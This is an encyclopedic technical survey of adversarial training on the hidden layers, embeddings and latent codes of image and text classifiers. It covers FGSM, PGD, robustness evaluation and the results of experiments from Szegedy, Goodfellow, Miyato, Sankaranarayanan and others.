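# Adversarial training on the hidden layers of image classifiers

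## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and hidden layers

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks harder to fool. During training, an algorithm alters each input to raise the network's error, and the network then trains on the altered input with its original label. Most research on the method concerns image classifiers, and the algorithm usually alters pixels. In a smaller line of work, which began in 2013, the algorithm alters the numbers that the network computes between the image and the answer, or the numbers from which a second network generates the image.

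An image classifier takes an image x, which is a list of pixel values, and passes it through a chain of layers to produce a score for each possible class. In the simplest classifiers, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. The results are the layer's activations, which are the next layer's input. The layers between the image and the final scores are the hidden layers.

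A loss function L compares the scores with the correct label y and returns a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. To train the network, an algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss, meaning how fast the loss changes with each weight, and an optimiser then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation works backwards through the layers, so it also computes the gradient with respect to each layer's activations and, one step further, with respect to the pixels.

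The experiments use standard datasets: MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in 10 and 100 classes), SVHN (house numbers cropped from street photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs, usually in 1,000 classes).

### Adversarial examples and how to find them

An adversarial example is an input that a classifier gets wrong even though it differs only slightly from one the classifier gets right. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term for neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change that would move an image into a wrong class of their choosing, and for every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. Random noise does far less harm. On MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial distortion averaging about 0.06 reduced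 the accuracy of small networks to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but the networks still classified about half of them correctly.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed adversarial examples to the large number of pixels in an image. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average magnitude m. Changing each value by a tiny amount ε, with the same sign as its weight, increases the sum by εmn. Because n is in the thousands even for a small colour photograph, the sum can change a lot without any single pixel changing visibly. Random changes of the same size would have much less effect because they would mostly cancel out.

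Most later work fixes a budget ε and looks for the change δ that does the most damage within it. The size of δ is measured by a norm. The infinity norm is the largest change to any pixel value. The 2-norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the ordinary length of δ as a vector. A common budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the infinity norm, which lets each pixel value change by at most 8 on its scale of 0 to 255. Another is 0.5 in the 2-norm, with pixel values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a 2-norm of about 1.7, so the second budget is tighter overall, although it allows a few values to change by much more than 8/255.

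Goodfellow and colleagues also supplied the cheapest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Here f is the classifier and ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The formula treats the loss as linear near x. A change δ then raises the loss by the sum of each pixel's change times its gradient. If no entry of δ can exceed ε in size, this sum is largest when every entry has size ε and the same sign as the matching gradient entry. Computing δ takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a network that made very few errors on ordinary digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered ones.

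The loss is not really linear, and a single long step can miss the worst point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) ]

The step size α is smaller than ε. If a step leaves the budget around the original image, the projection Π moves the result back to the nearest point inside. Attackers often start each of several runs from a random point within the budget and keep the result that is worst for the classifier.

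### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula. With θ for the network's weights and E for the average over images and labels, the aim is

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is training, and in practice the two alternate. For each batch of images, PGD searches for a δ that gives a high loss, and the optimiser then updates the weights on x + δ as if these were ordinary training images. PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum, but when Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the runs ended at very similar loss values. This suggests that points with much higher loss, if they exist, are hard to find by following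 gradients.

In their CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training improved resistance to attack but lowered accuracy on unaltered images. A wide network classified 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after training against seven-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. Under attack with the same budget, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD. Networks trained only against FGSM with large budgets learned to handle the narrow set of altered images that FGSM produces but had no resistance to PGD.

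### Pixels, hidden activations and latent codes

The δ in the min-max formula can also be a change to the output of a hidden layer. For a given layer, let h be the part of the network from the image up to that layer and g the part from there to the class scores, so that f(x) = g(h(x)). *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (Kumari, Singh and colleagues, 2019) splits networks this way and adds perturbations to h(x). *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* (Park and Lee, 2021) writes the objective for any set of layers at once and counts the image as layer 0, so the pixel attack is a special case.

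A generative model adds a stage in front of the classifier. Its generator G turns a vector z, the latent code, into an image x = G(z). The classifier then computes the activations h(x), and g maps these to the scores. A perturbation can be added to z, x or h(x).

| Where the change enters | Loss that the attack maximises | What the budget limits |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | L(g(h(x + δ)), y) | Change in pixel values |
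| Hidden activations | L(g(h(x) + δ), y) | Change in one layer's activations |
| Latent code | L(g(h(G(z + δ))), y) | Change in the generator's input |

FGSM and PGD can be applied to all of them by taking the gradient at the point where δ enters. Kumari et al. and Park and Lee use "latent" for a classifier's hidden activations, while papers on generative models use it for z, which is a different object in a different network.

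Adding a perturbation to h(x) may produce activations that no image would produce, so an attacker who controls only the image may have no way to cause them. Every pixel attack δ, however, changes the hidden activations by h(x + δ) − h(x). If g withstood every such change that a pixel attack within the budget could cause, the whole network would withstand the attack. But h is also trained, and the hidden-layer objective does not stop it from turning a small change in pixels into a large change in activations. Kumari and colleagues express this relation with Lipschitz constants, which bound how much a function's output can change for a given change in its input. The constant of f is at most the constant of g times that of h. Making g less sensitive therefore helps only if h does not become more sensitive in exchange.

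The budget is also harder to choose. A viewer can judge whether a change of 8/255 in the pixels is visible, but there is no similar check for activations, and their scale differs from layer to layer. Kumari and colleagues measured how far pixel attacks moved the chosen layer's activations on average and set the hidden budget in proportion to that average. Hidden-layer budgets from different papers are therefore seldom comparable, even when the numbers are similar.

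Changing the latent code always produces an image, and usually one that looks natural. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) used an encoder, a network that maps an image to its code, then shifted the code and decoded it again. One shift removed the tail of a handwritten 8. Researchers picture realistic images as a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values, and images made this way as points on or near that surface. However, a large enough shift can turn a 5 into a real 6, and a classifier that then labels it "6" is correct. Stutz and colleagues therefore define an on-manifold adversarial example as an altered image that the classifier gets wrong even though the original label is still the most probable one under the true distribution of the data.

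The space used for adversarial training affects which attacks a classifier can resist. In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) found that training on changes to the latent code left classifiers with almost no defence against PGD attacks on pixels, and that training on pixel changes gave little protection against attacks on the latent code.

### Why researchers left pixel space

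One motive for perturbing hidden layers was accuracy on ordinary images, which adversarial training on pixels tends to lower. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 96 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a closely related architecture and found the adversarially trained ones 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average. In *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa (2017) perturbed hidden layers mainly as a regulariser, which makes training harder to keep a network from fitting chance patterns in its training set. Szegedy and colleagues had already tried perturbing hidden layers for the same purpose in 2013.

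To improve robustness, Kumari and colleagues studied networks that had already been adversarially trained on pixels. They found that small changes to the hidden activations still caused many errors, which suggested that training on pixels alone was not enough.

Park and Lee were concerned with how much computation adversarial training takes. Seven-step PGD needs seven forward and backward passes for each batch before the weights can be updated, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual. A single backward pass already computes the gradients at every hidden layer on its way to the pixels, and a method that uses them gets several perturbations with about as much computation as FGSM.

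### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is, strictly, the share that it classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a large network, and Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Papers therefore report accuracy under a particular attack. This is only an upper bound, because a network that classifies an image correctly after twenty steps of PGD may still misclassify it under a better attack. A reported robust accuracy means little unless the paper also states the attack and the budget.

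The bound can be very loose when a defence causes gradient masking, where the gradients stop pointing towards adversarial examples that still exist. This can happen by accident. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by a large constant leaves every decision unchanged, but it raises the network's confidence so close to 100% that the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, so the network looks robust.

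Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of those completely and one in part. Adversarial training with PGD was not among the seven. They also listed warning signs of masked gradients, such as when a one-step attack outperforms an iterative one, when an attack without access to the gradients outperforms one with access, or when an attack that may change the pixels without limit still fails on some images.

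*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) responded to this record by introducing AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically, one using the ordinary loss and the other a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the class scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help. It doesn't use gradients, so masking them does not stop it. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

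AutoAttack uses the same settings for every defence, so evaluators can't tune it badly, by mistake or on purpose. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 of them. They proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

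RobustBench, a public leaderboard, adopted AutoAttack as its standard test, with infinity-norm budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. It excludes networks that behave randomly, have zero gradients or run an optimisation loop for each image, because AutoAttack is less reliable on them. It also invites adaptive attacks, which are designed for a specific defence. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 survey of the leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%.

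## The first experiments: perturb the input or the hidden layers?

In the 2013 paper that introduced adversarial examples, Christian Szegedy and colleagues also perturbed hidden layers and found this more useful than perturbing the image. A year later, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues described the evidence as inconsistent and usually got better results by perturbing the image. Szegedy and Goodfellow worked on both papers.

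### A pool of adversarial examples for each layer

Szegedy and colleagues used a small MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 sigmoid units each, whose outputs always lie between 0 and 1. The training algorithm kept a pool of adversarial examples for each layer. The input pool held altered images, and the hidden-layer pools held altered activation vectors. An optimiser called L-BFGS produced these examples by searching for a small change that led to a wrong class. Training alternated between two steps. In one, all the layers above a pool trained on its examples, with the correct labels, alongside the ordinary training data. In the other, the algorithm replaced a random part of each pool with new examples made against the current weights.

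The network's error on unaltered test digits fell below 1.2%. A network of the same size had an error of 1.6% with weight decay alone, a penalty on large weights, and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. On the 10,000 digits in the MNIST test set, that is about ten fewer errors than with dropout and forty fewer than with weight decay. Szegedy and colleagues saw an improvement only when they generated adversarial examples for the output of each layer. Examples for the higher layers seemed much more useful than those for the input or the lower layers. They described this as an initial observation, did not report separate error rates for the layers, and left a systematic comparison for later.

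The procedure was also slow, because L-BFGS had to solve an optimisation problem for every example at every layer. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues later called the procedure cumbersome even for networks of five to ten layers.

### Better results from the input

FGSM avoided most of that computation, so Goodfellow and colleagues could make new adversarial images at every training step. They trained on the average of two losses, one on the original image and one on its FGSM version. Their networks used maxout units, which *Maxout Networks* (Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues, 2013) had introduced. A maxout unit computes several weighted sums of its inputs and outputs the largest. Unlike a sigmoid unit, it has no upper limit on its output.

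A maxout network with 240 units per layer and dropout had an error of 0.94% on unaltered MNIST digits, and adversarial training lowered this to 0.84%. With 1,600 units per layer, the network overfitted without adversarial training and its error rose to 1.14%. With adversarial training, the larger network's error was 0.77% in four runs and 0.83% in a fifth, for an average of 0.782%. It misclassified 17.9% of digits altered by FGSM at ε = 0.25, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network without adversarial training. A network trained instead on images with random noise of the same size, with ε added to or subtracted from each pixel at random, still misclassified 86.2% of the FGSM images.

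All these figures come from perturbing the image. Goodfellow and colleagues gave no error rates for perturbing the hidden layers, but they did describe the results. In networks with unbounded units, training made the hidden activations very large, and perturbing the input usually worked better. In a model based on research on the macaque visual cortex, which had saturating units (units whose output levels off), perturbing the hidden layers worked about as well as perturbing the input. Bounded units removed the disadvantage of perturbing hidden layers but did not reproduce the advantage that Szegedy and colleagues had reported.

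Sigmoid networks can benefit from input perturbations too. Nøkland (2015), in *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient*, trained MNIST networks only on FGSM images, with ε = 0.08. With two hidden layers of 800 sigmoid units, the error on unaltered digits averaged 1.00%, compared with 1.60% in earlier published work on an ordinarily trained network of that size. Sigmoid units therefore probably don't explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw no benefit from perturbing the input alone. Their network was much smaller, and they looked for the smallest change that caused an error, whereas FGSM takes a step of fixed size. Either difference could explain their result, but neither paper tested them.

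The two papers also conflict over whether perturbing the last hidden layer helps. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial training clearly helps only if the part of the network above the perturbation has the capacity to resist it. A network with at least one hidden layer can approximate any function if that layer has enough units, so it can keep its scores nearly constant around each training point while giving different points different scores. Above the last hidden layer, only a weighted sum and a conversion to probabilities remain, and a weighted sum can't level off around each point. Perturbing this layer should therefore lead to underfitting, meaning that the network fails to fit even its training data. They did see underfitting, and none of their best results with hidden-layer perturbations came from perturbing the last hidden layer. Szegedy and colleagues got the most benefit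 from examples generated for the "higher layers", which presumably included the last hidden layer because their network had only two.

### How large activations defeat a fixed budget

The growth of activations is the more general objection because it applies to every hidden layer with unbounded units. Consider a network with one input x, one hidden unit h = wx and an output vh. With w = 1 and v = 2, the output is 2x, and an attacker who can change h by up to 0.5 can shift the output by up to 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. With w = 10 and v = 0.2, the output is still 2x, but the same attacker can shift it by at most 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

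| | w = 1, v = 2 | w = 10, v = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden activation at x = 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Output at x = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Output shift from changing h by 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Output shift from changing x by 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The second network looks ten times more robust to hidden-layer perturbations, but a pixel attack does the same damage as before. With w = 100 and v = 0.02, the hidden perturbation would shift the output by 0.01.

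Networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, have the same freedom. Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015) point out in *Path-SGD* that multiplying all the weights into a unit by c and dividing all the weights out of it by c therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) gives the version for units with an added constant, which must also be multiplied by c, and allows a different c for every hidden unit. Perturbing several layers at once does not help, because multiplying the first layer's weights and the constants in all the hidden layers by ten makes every hidden activation ten times larger, and dividing the final layer's weights by ten then restores the original scores.

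Under the min-max objective, a network with low loss on unaltered images can therefore bring its loss under hidden-layer attack arbitrarily close to that value by scaling up, without learning anything that would help against a pixel attack.

Gradient descent also tends to move in this direction. Suppose that x = 1 and that a higher output favours the correct class. The worst perturbation lowers h by 0.5, so the output under attack is v(w − 0.5), which is 1.0 when w = 1 and v = 2. Raising w by 0.1 adds 0.2 to the output with or without the attack. Raising v by 0.1 adds 0.05 under attack, instead of 0.1. The perturbation halves the benefit of a larger v but leaves the benefit of a larger w unchanged, so training shifts weight from v to w.

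Weight decay restrains this growth, since the squares of w = 10 and v = 0.2 sum to about 100, compared with 5 for the original pair. Szegedy and colleagues used weight decay, and their sigmoid units could not exceed 1. Searching for the smallest harmful change gave further protection, because that change grows with the activations. For example, bringing the output from 2 down to 0 requires lowering h by 1 in the first network and by 10 in the second.

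Goodfellow and colleagues tried to remove the problem by rotating the hidden activation vector instead of adding something to it. Rotating a vector by a small angle moves its tip by roughly the angle times the vector's length, so a vector ten times longer moves ten times further and large activations bring no advantage. They trained maxout networks this way, but the regularising effect was much weaker than that of perturbing the input. They had also found small rotations weaker than FGSM in general, and suggested that the resulting examples may be too easy to learn.

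In *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) compared the two approaches directly and published the error rates. They divided a network into a lower part, which computes a representation of the image, and an upper part, which classifies it. One version of their training perturbed the image and the other the representation, both with a single gradient step of fixed length. They then attacked the pixels of the test images, limiting the perturbation's 2-norm to 1.5 on MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images and under the strongest of their attacks.

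| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout only | 98.2% | 19.3% | 89.5% | 68.7% |
| Perturbed image | 99.0% | 86.2% | 89.0% | 75.9% |
| Perturbed representation | 98.6% | 64.6% | 83.2% | 57.4% |

On MNIST, perturbing the representation did protect against this attack, though less than perturbing the image. On CIFAR-10 it was worse than dropout alone on both measures. The MNIST comparison is not exact because the networks differed in size. The attacks also took only one step and were weak by later standards, since a network without adversarial training still scored 68.7%. Huang and colleagues noticed that a small change to the image caused a much larger change in the representation of their trained networks, and they left the problem open. Their observation fits the scaling argument, where a pixel change of 0.1 with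 w = 10 moves h by 1.0, twice the hidden budget in the example. But they did not report whether the activations had grown, so the lower part may have been more sensitive for some other reason.

### Normalised word embeddings

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, dealt with the scaling problem in a text classifier. Words are discrete, so they can't be changed slightly the way pixels can. But the classifier first looks up each word in a table of vectors, called embeddings, and passes these to the layers above. Miyato and colleagues perturbed the embeddings. The network learns these embeddings along with its other weights, so it could make any perturbation of fixed size insignificant by making the embeddings very large.

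To prevent this, they replaced each word's embedding v_k with a normalised version before perturbing it:

v̄_k = (v_k − E(v)) / √Var(v)

E(v) is the average embedding and Var(v) is the variance, both computed for each coordinate and weighted by word frequency in the training texts. Multiplying the whole embedding table by ten also multiplies the average and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) by ten, so v̄_k stays the same. The layers above therefore receive vectors on a fixed scale, like the pixels an image classifier receives.

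The perturbation is a single step. Let s be all the normalised embeddings of a text joined into one long vector, and g the gradient, with respect to s, of the log-probability of the correct label. The perturbation is

r = −ε · g / ‖g‖₂

The perturbation r is a step of length ε in the direction that lowers the correct label's probability fastest. Training adds the loss on s + r to the ordinary loss. A second version, virtual adversarial training, searches for the perturbation that most changes the network's predicted probabilities and trains the network to keep them the same. This requires no labels, so it can also use unlabelled text.

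Miyato and colleagues tested both on an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word, after pretraining it to predict the next word. They used five datasets:

- IMDB, with 25,000 labelled film reviews for training
- Elec, with about 25,000 Amazon reviews of electronics
- Rotten Tomatoes, with about 9,600 short extracts from film reviews
- RCV1, with about 15,600 Reuters news articles in 55 topics
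- DBpedia, with 560,000 Wikipedia pages in 14 categories

Every dataset except DBpedia also came with unlabelled text. For Rotten Tomatoes, this text was a separate collection of Amazon reviews. The baseline in the table of test errors has the same pretraining, normalisation and dropout on the embeddings.

| Dataset | Baseline | Adversarial | Virtual adversarial | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 7.39% | 6.21% | 5.91% | 6.09% |
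| Elec | 6.24% | 5.61% | 5.54% | 5.40% |
| RCV1 | 7.40% | 7.12% | 7.05% | 6.97% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 17.9% | 16.8% | 19.1% | 16.6% |
| DBpedia | 0.90% | 0.79% | 0.76% | not reported |

Adversarial training lowered the error on every dataset. Virtual adversarial training alone did worse than the baseline on Rotten Tomatoes. Miyato and colleagues suspected that the loss on millions of unlabelled reviews had outweighed the loss on the labelled ones, which were few and short.

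Two controls on IMDB help explain the gains. Without normalisation the baseline's error was 7.33%, so normalising the embeddings did not by itself improve accuracy. Random perturbations lowered the error only to 7.20% with labelled texts and 6.78% with unlabelled texts added, so the direction of the perturbation mattered. No run used adversarial training without normalisation, so the experiment does not measure how much harm large embeddings would have done.

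Adversarial training also made the word embeddings better suited to the task. "Good" and "bad" occur in similar sentences, and in the baseline network "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good". After adversarial training, it was the nineteenth nearest. If the two words are close together, a small perturbation can reverse the meaning of a review, so training against such perturbations pushes them apart.

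Miyato and colleagues proposed the method only as a regulariser. They made no claim about defence, because a perturbed embedding usually matches no word and an attacker who supplies text has no access to the embeddings. Researchers later perturbed embeddings in much larger language models for safety.

### Scaling the budget to the layer

The scale of hidden activations differs between layers and changes during training, so a perturbation budget of 0.5 may be large in one layer and negligible in the next, or start large and become negligible by the end of training. A method that perturbs hidden layers must either fix the scale of the activations, as normalisation does for embeddings, or adjust the budget to match it.

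One way to adjust the budget is to make it a fixed proportion of the size of the activations, as Casper and colleagues did for each batch in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024). If the attacker in the toy network may change h by half its value at x = 1, the output shifts by 1.0 whether w is 1 or 10. Kumari and colleagues' budget has the same property because it is proportional to the displacement that pixel attacks cause, which also grows with w.

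Not every adjustment has this effect. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, who perturbed each batch with gradients saved from the previous one, multiplied ε by the range of the gradients at each layer. If activations grow tenfold and the weights above them shrink to match, the gradients at that layer shrink tenfold, and so does the perturbation budget. The smaller perturbation then passes through smaller weights, so the output shift becomes a hundred times smaller. In their networks, the perturbation came after batch normalisation, which divides each activation by its standard deviation across the batch, so the activations could grow only through a multiplier that the network learns.

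## Perturbing hidden layers to improve accuracy on clean images

Experiments on small networks in 2013 and 2014 gave conflicting results on whether perturbing hidden layers was worthwhile. Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa revisited the question with much deeper networks in a 2018 AAAI paper. They wanted a regulariser, so they judged their method mainly by accuracy on unaltered test images. To avoid the extra computation of searching for perturbations, they reused gradients that training had already computed.

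### Reusing gradients from the previous batch

Most of their experiments used VGG networks, which are plain chains of convolutional layers, and ResNets, which add each block's input to its output so that much longer chains can be trained. They inserted an extra layer into every convolutional block, between batch normalisation and the ReLU. For each activation, this layer stores a single sign, plus or minus. Training then runs as follows:

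1. The first batch passes through the network unperturbed, and backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss at every block.
2. Each inserted layer stores the sign of the gradient that reaches it.
3. When the next batch arrives, each inserted layer adds ε times the stored signs to the activations.
4. Backpropagation computes the loss gradients for this perturbed batch. The optimiser uses them to update the weights, and the inserted layers replace their old signs with the new ones.
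5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until training ends. The inserted layers then come out, which leaves an ordinary network.

FGSM training needs one forward and one backward pass to find the perturbation, and another pair to update the weights. This method uses a single pair for both, because backpropagation already computes the gradient at every block. It only adds the memory for the signs and one addition per activation. However, the signs applied to each image come from the image in the same position in the previous batch, and from weights that are one update old.

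Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa argue that such a perturbation does harm because the previous image usually belongs to another class, so its gradient pushes the current activations towards a wrong class. Random shuffling is enough to make the classes usually differ, since two random images share a class only about one time in ten on CIFAR-10 and one time in a hundred on CIFAR-100.

For example, suppose the previous image was a cat, and the network gave "cat" a probability of 0.70, "dog" 0.25 and "truck" 0.05. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to each class score is the predicted probability, minus 1 for the correct class. That gives −0.30 for cat, +0.25 for dog and +0.05 for truck. A step along the gradient therefore lowers the cat score and raises the dog score more than the truck score. If the current image is a truck, a large enough step changes the prediction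 to "dog". But if the current image is a dog, the same step makes the correct answer more likely, so the step doesn't always hurt an image of a different class. It also hurts a second cat image, because it lowers the cat score.

The better argument for the method comes from an experiment by Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa on a small CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training. The network classified 92.4% of test images correctly. When they perturbed all its hidden layers with gradients from the previous sample at ε = 0.1, its accuracy fell to 21.7%. FGSM on the pixels with the same ε lowered it only to 41.6%. The experiment shows that gradients from one image can damage the classification of another, although applying the previous sample's gradients to the pixels alone had almost no effect. It does not show that hidden layers are more vulnerable than pixels, because ε applies to different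 quantities in the two attacks, and one attack perturbs every hidden layer while the other perturbs only the image.

Random perturbations did not have this effect either. In a VGG network, a straight line could still easily separate the final-layer activations of two classes after random perturbations at every layer, while perturbations based on the stored gradients mixed the two classes.

### Accuracy gains and the strength of the baselines

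The method raised test accuracy on every network and dataset that Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa tried. The CIFAR figures are averages over five runs.

| Network and dataset | Ordinary training | Layerwise perturbation | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.1% | 92.65% | 0.55 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 90.27% | 91.1% | 0.83 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 91.53% | 94.1% | 2.57 |
| VGG, CIFAR-100 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 2.5 |
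| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 64.0% | 66.9% | 2.9 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 68.2% | 71.4% | 3.2 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 56.1% | 59.2% | 3.1 |

The ordinarily trained ResNets overfitted when trained too long, so Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa stopped training them early and reported their best results. The perturbed networks kept learning for longer and needed no early stopping, as one would expect if the perturbations act as a regulariser.

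The size of these gains also depends on how well the ordinary networks were trained. In the CIFAR experiments, Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa used random flips as their only data augmentation, so the perturbations may have made up for a lack of stronger augmentation.

A test on Wide ResNets, which have more channels per layer, is less open to this objection. Training used random crops as well as flips, and minimized the average of the clean loss and the perturbed loss. WRN-28-10, a network with 36.5 million weights, had an error of 3.62% on CIFAR-10 and 17.1% on CIFAR-100. The published errors for the same architecture were 4.00% and 19.25%, or 3.89% and 18.85% with dropout. The published error on CIFAR-100 was 18.3% even for a larger network with 51 million weights and dropout. These baselines came from the original Wide ResNet paper rather than new runs, so differences in the training schedule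 may account for part of the improvement.

The comparison with dropout on VGG used the same training code throughout:

| VGG training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 92.1% | 69.8% |
| Dropout | 92.5% | 70.5% |
| Layerwise perturbation | 92.7% | 72.3% |
| Both | 93.2% | 73.1% |

On CIFAR-100, perturbation alone raised accuracy on clean images by 2.5 points, and dropout alone raised it by 0.7. Using both raised it by 3.3 points, close to the sum of the separate gains, so the perturbations probably help in a way that dropout does not.

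Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa also varied how many layers they perturbed. They started with a VGG network that scored 89.4% on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, and added perturbations from the first convolutional layer onwards. As they extended the perturbations to deeper layers, accuracy rose to 89.5%, 89.6%, 90.2%, 91.1% and finally 91.3%. They took this as support for the 2013 observation that the deeper layers matter most. However, each step increased the number of perturbed layers as well as their depth, and they did not perturb the deeper layers alone.

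### What the perturbations do to a network's sensitivity

To see how the method changes a network, Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa trained a small one, with two fully connected layers of 1,024 and 512 units, on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy was 39.5% with ordinary training, 40.5% with FGSM training on pixels and 43.3% with layerwise perturbation.

They then computed the Jacobian of each network's encoder, the part that turns an image into hidden activations. The Jacobian is a matrix of the rates at which each activation changes with each pixel. Its singular values measure how sensitive the encoder is to small changes in the image. The largest is the factor by which the encoder scales a small change in the most sensitive direction, and the later ones are the factors for successively less sensitive directions, each at right angles to those before it.

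The ordinarily trained network had large singular values in many directions. FGSM training on pixels shrank all of them, including the largest, while layerwise perturbation shrank mainly the smaller ones and left more of the sensitivity in the directions with the largest values.

Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa infer that the leading directions carry the differences between images that a classifier needs, while the trailing ones carry variation it can ignore. On this account, layerwise perturbation improves clean accuracy by removing sensitivity only along the trailing directions. But an attacker who perturbs pixels can use the leading directions too. For small changes, the largest singular value acts as the Lipschitz constant of h, the lower part of the network, and the hidden-layer objective does not force this constant down. FGSM training on pixels does, but the network loses some of the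 information it uses on clean images.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. The network was shallow, used no convolutions and misclassified more than half of the test images. Its small size made it practical to compute the full Jacobian, but nobody checked whether the pattern holds in the VGG networks or ResNets that produced the main results.

A different explanation comes from Li (2026), in *Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning*, who connects hidden-layer perturbations with changes to the weights. Suppose a layer computes Wa from its input a, before any nonlinearity, and an attacker adds δ. The result is the same as if the weights had changed:

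Wa + δ = (W + δaᵀ/‖a‖²) a

Training on harmful values of δ therefore resembles training the network to keep its loss low when W changes slightly. Researchers call weights with this property a flat minimum, and many associate flat minima with better accuracy on new data. However, the equivalence holds for only one image at a time, because another image has a different a and needs a different change in W to produce the same δ. Low loss under hidden-layer perturbation does not prove that a network has reached a flat minimum in the usual sense, where a single change to the weights affects every image.

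### Clean accuracy against resistance to FGSM

Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa compared five kinds of training on CIFAR-10, without dropout or data augmentation, and attacked the pixels of the test images with FGSM. Of the two layerwise versions, "joint" training averages the clean loss and the perturbed loss, while the other trains on perturbed activations only.

| Training | Clean | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.04 | ε = 0.06 | ε = 0.1 |
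|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 67.5% | 49.6% | 41.2% | 34.7% |
| FGSM on pixels, joint | 88.7% | 86.4% | 84.1% | 81.4% | 77.1% |
| FGSM on hidden layers, joint | 90.9% | 87.8% | 83.9% | 79.7% | 69.9% |
| Stored gradients | 91.2% | 88.0% | 83.8% | 79.1% | 68.4% |
| Stored gradients, joint | 91.5% | 86.1% | 81.4% | 75.7% | 64.8% |

Among the four adversarially trained networks, the higher the accuracy on clean images, the lower the accuracy under FGSM attack at ε = 0.1. Adversarial training on pixels gives the most resistance to FGSM, but it is the only one of the four methods with lower clean accuracy than ordinary training. Adding clean activations to the loss of the stored-gradient method raises its clean accuracy from 91.2% to 91.5% and lowers its accuracy under attack from 68.4% to 64.8%.

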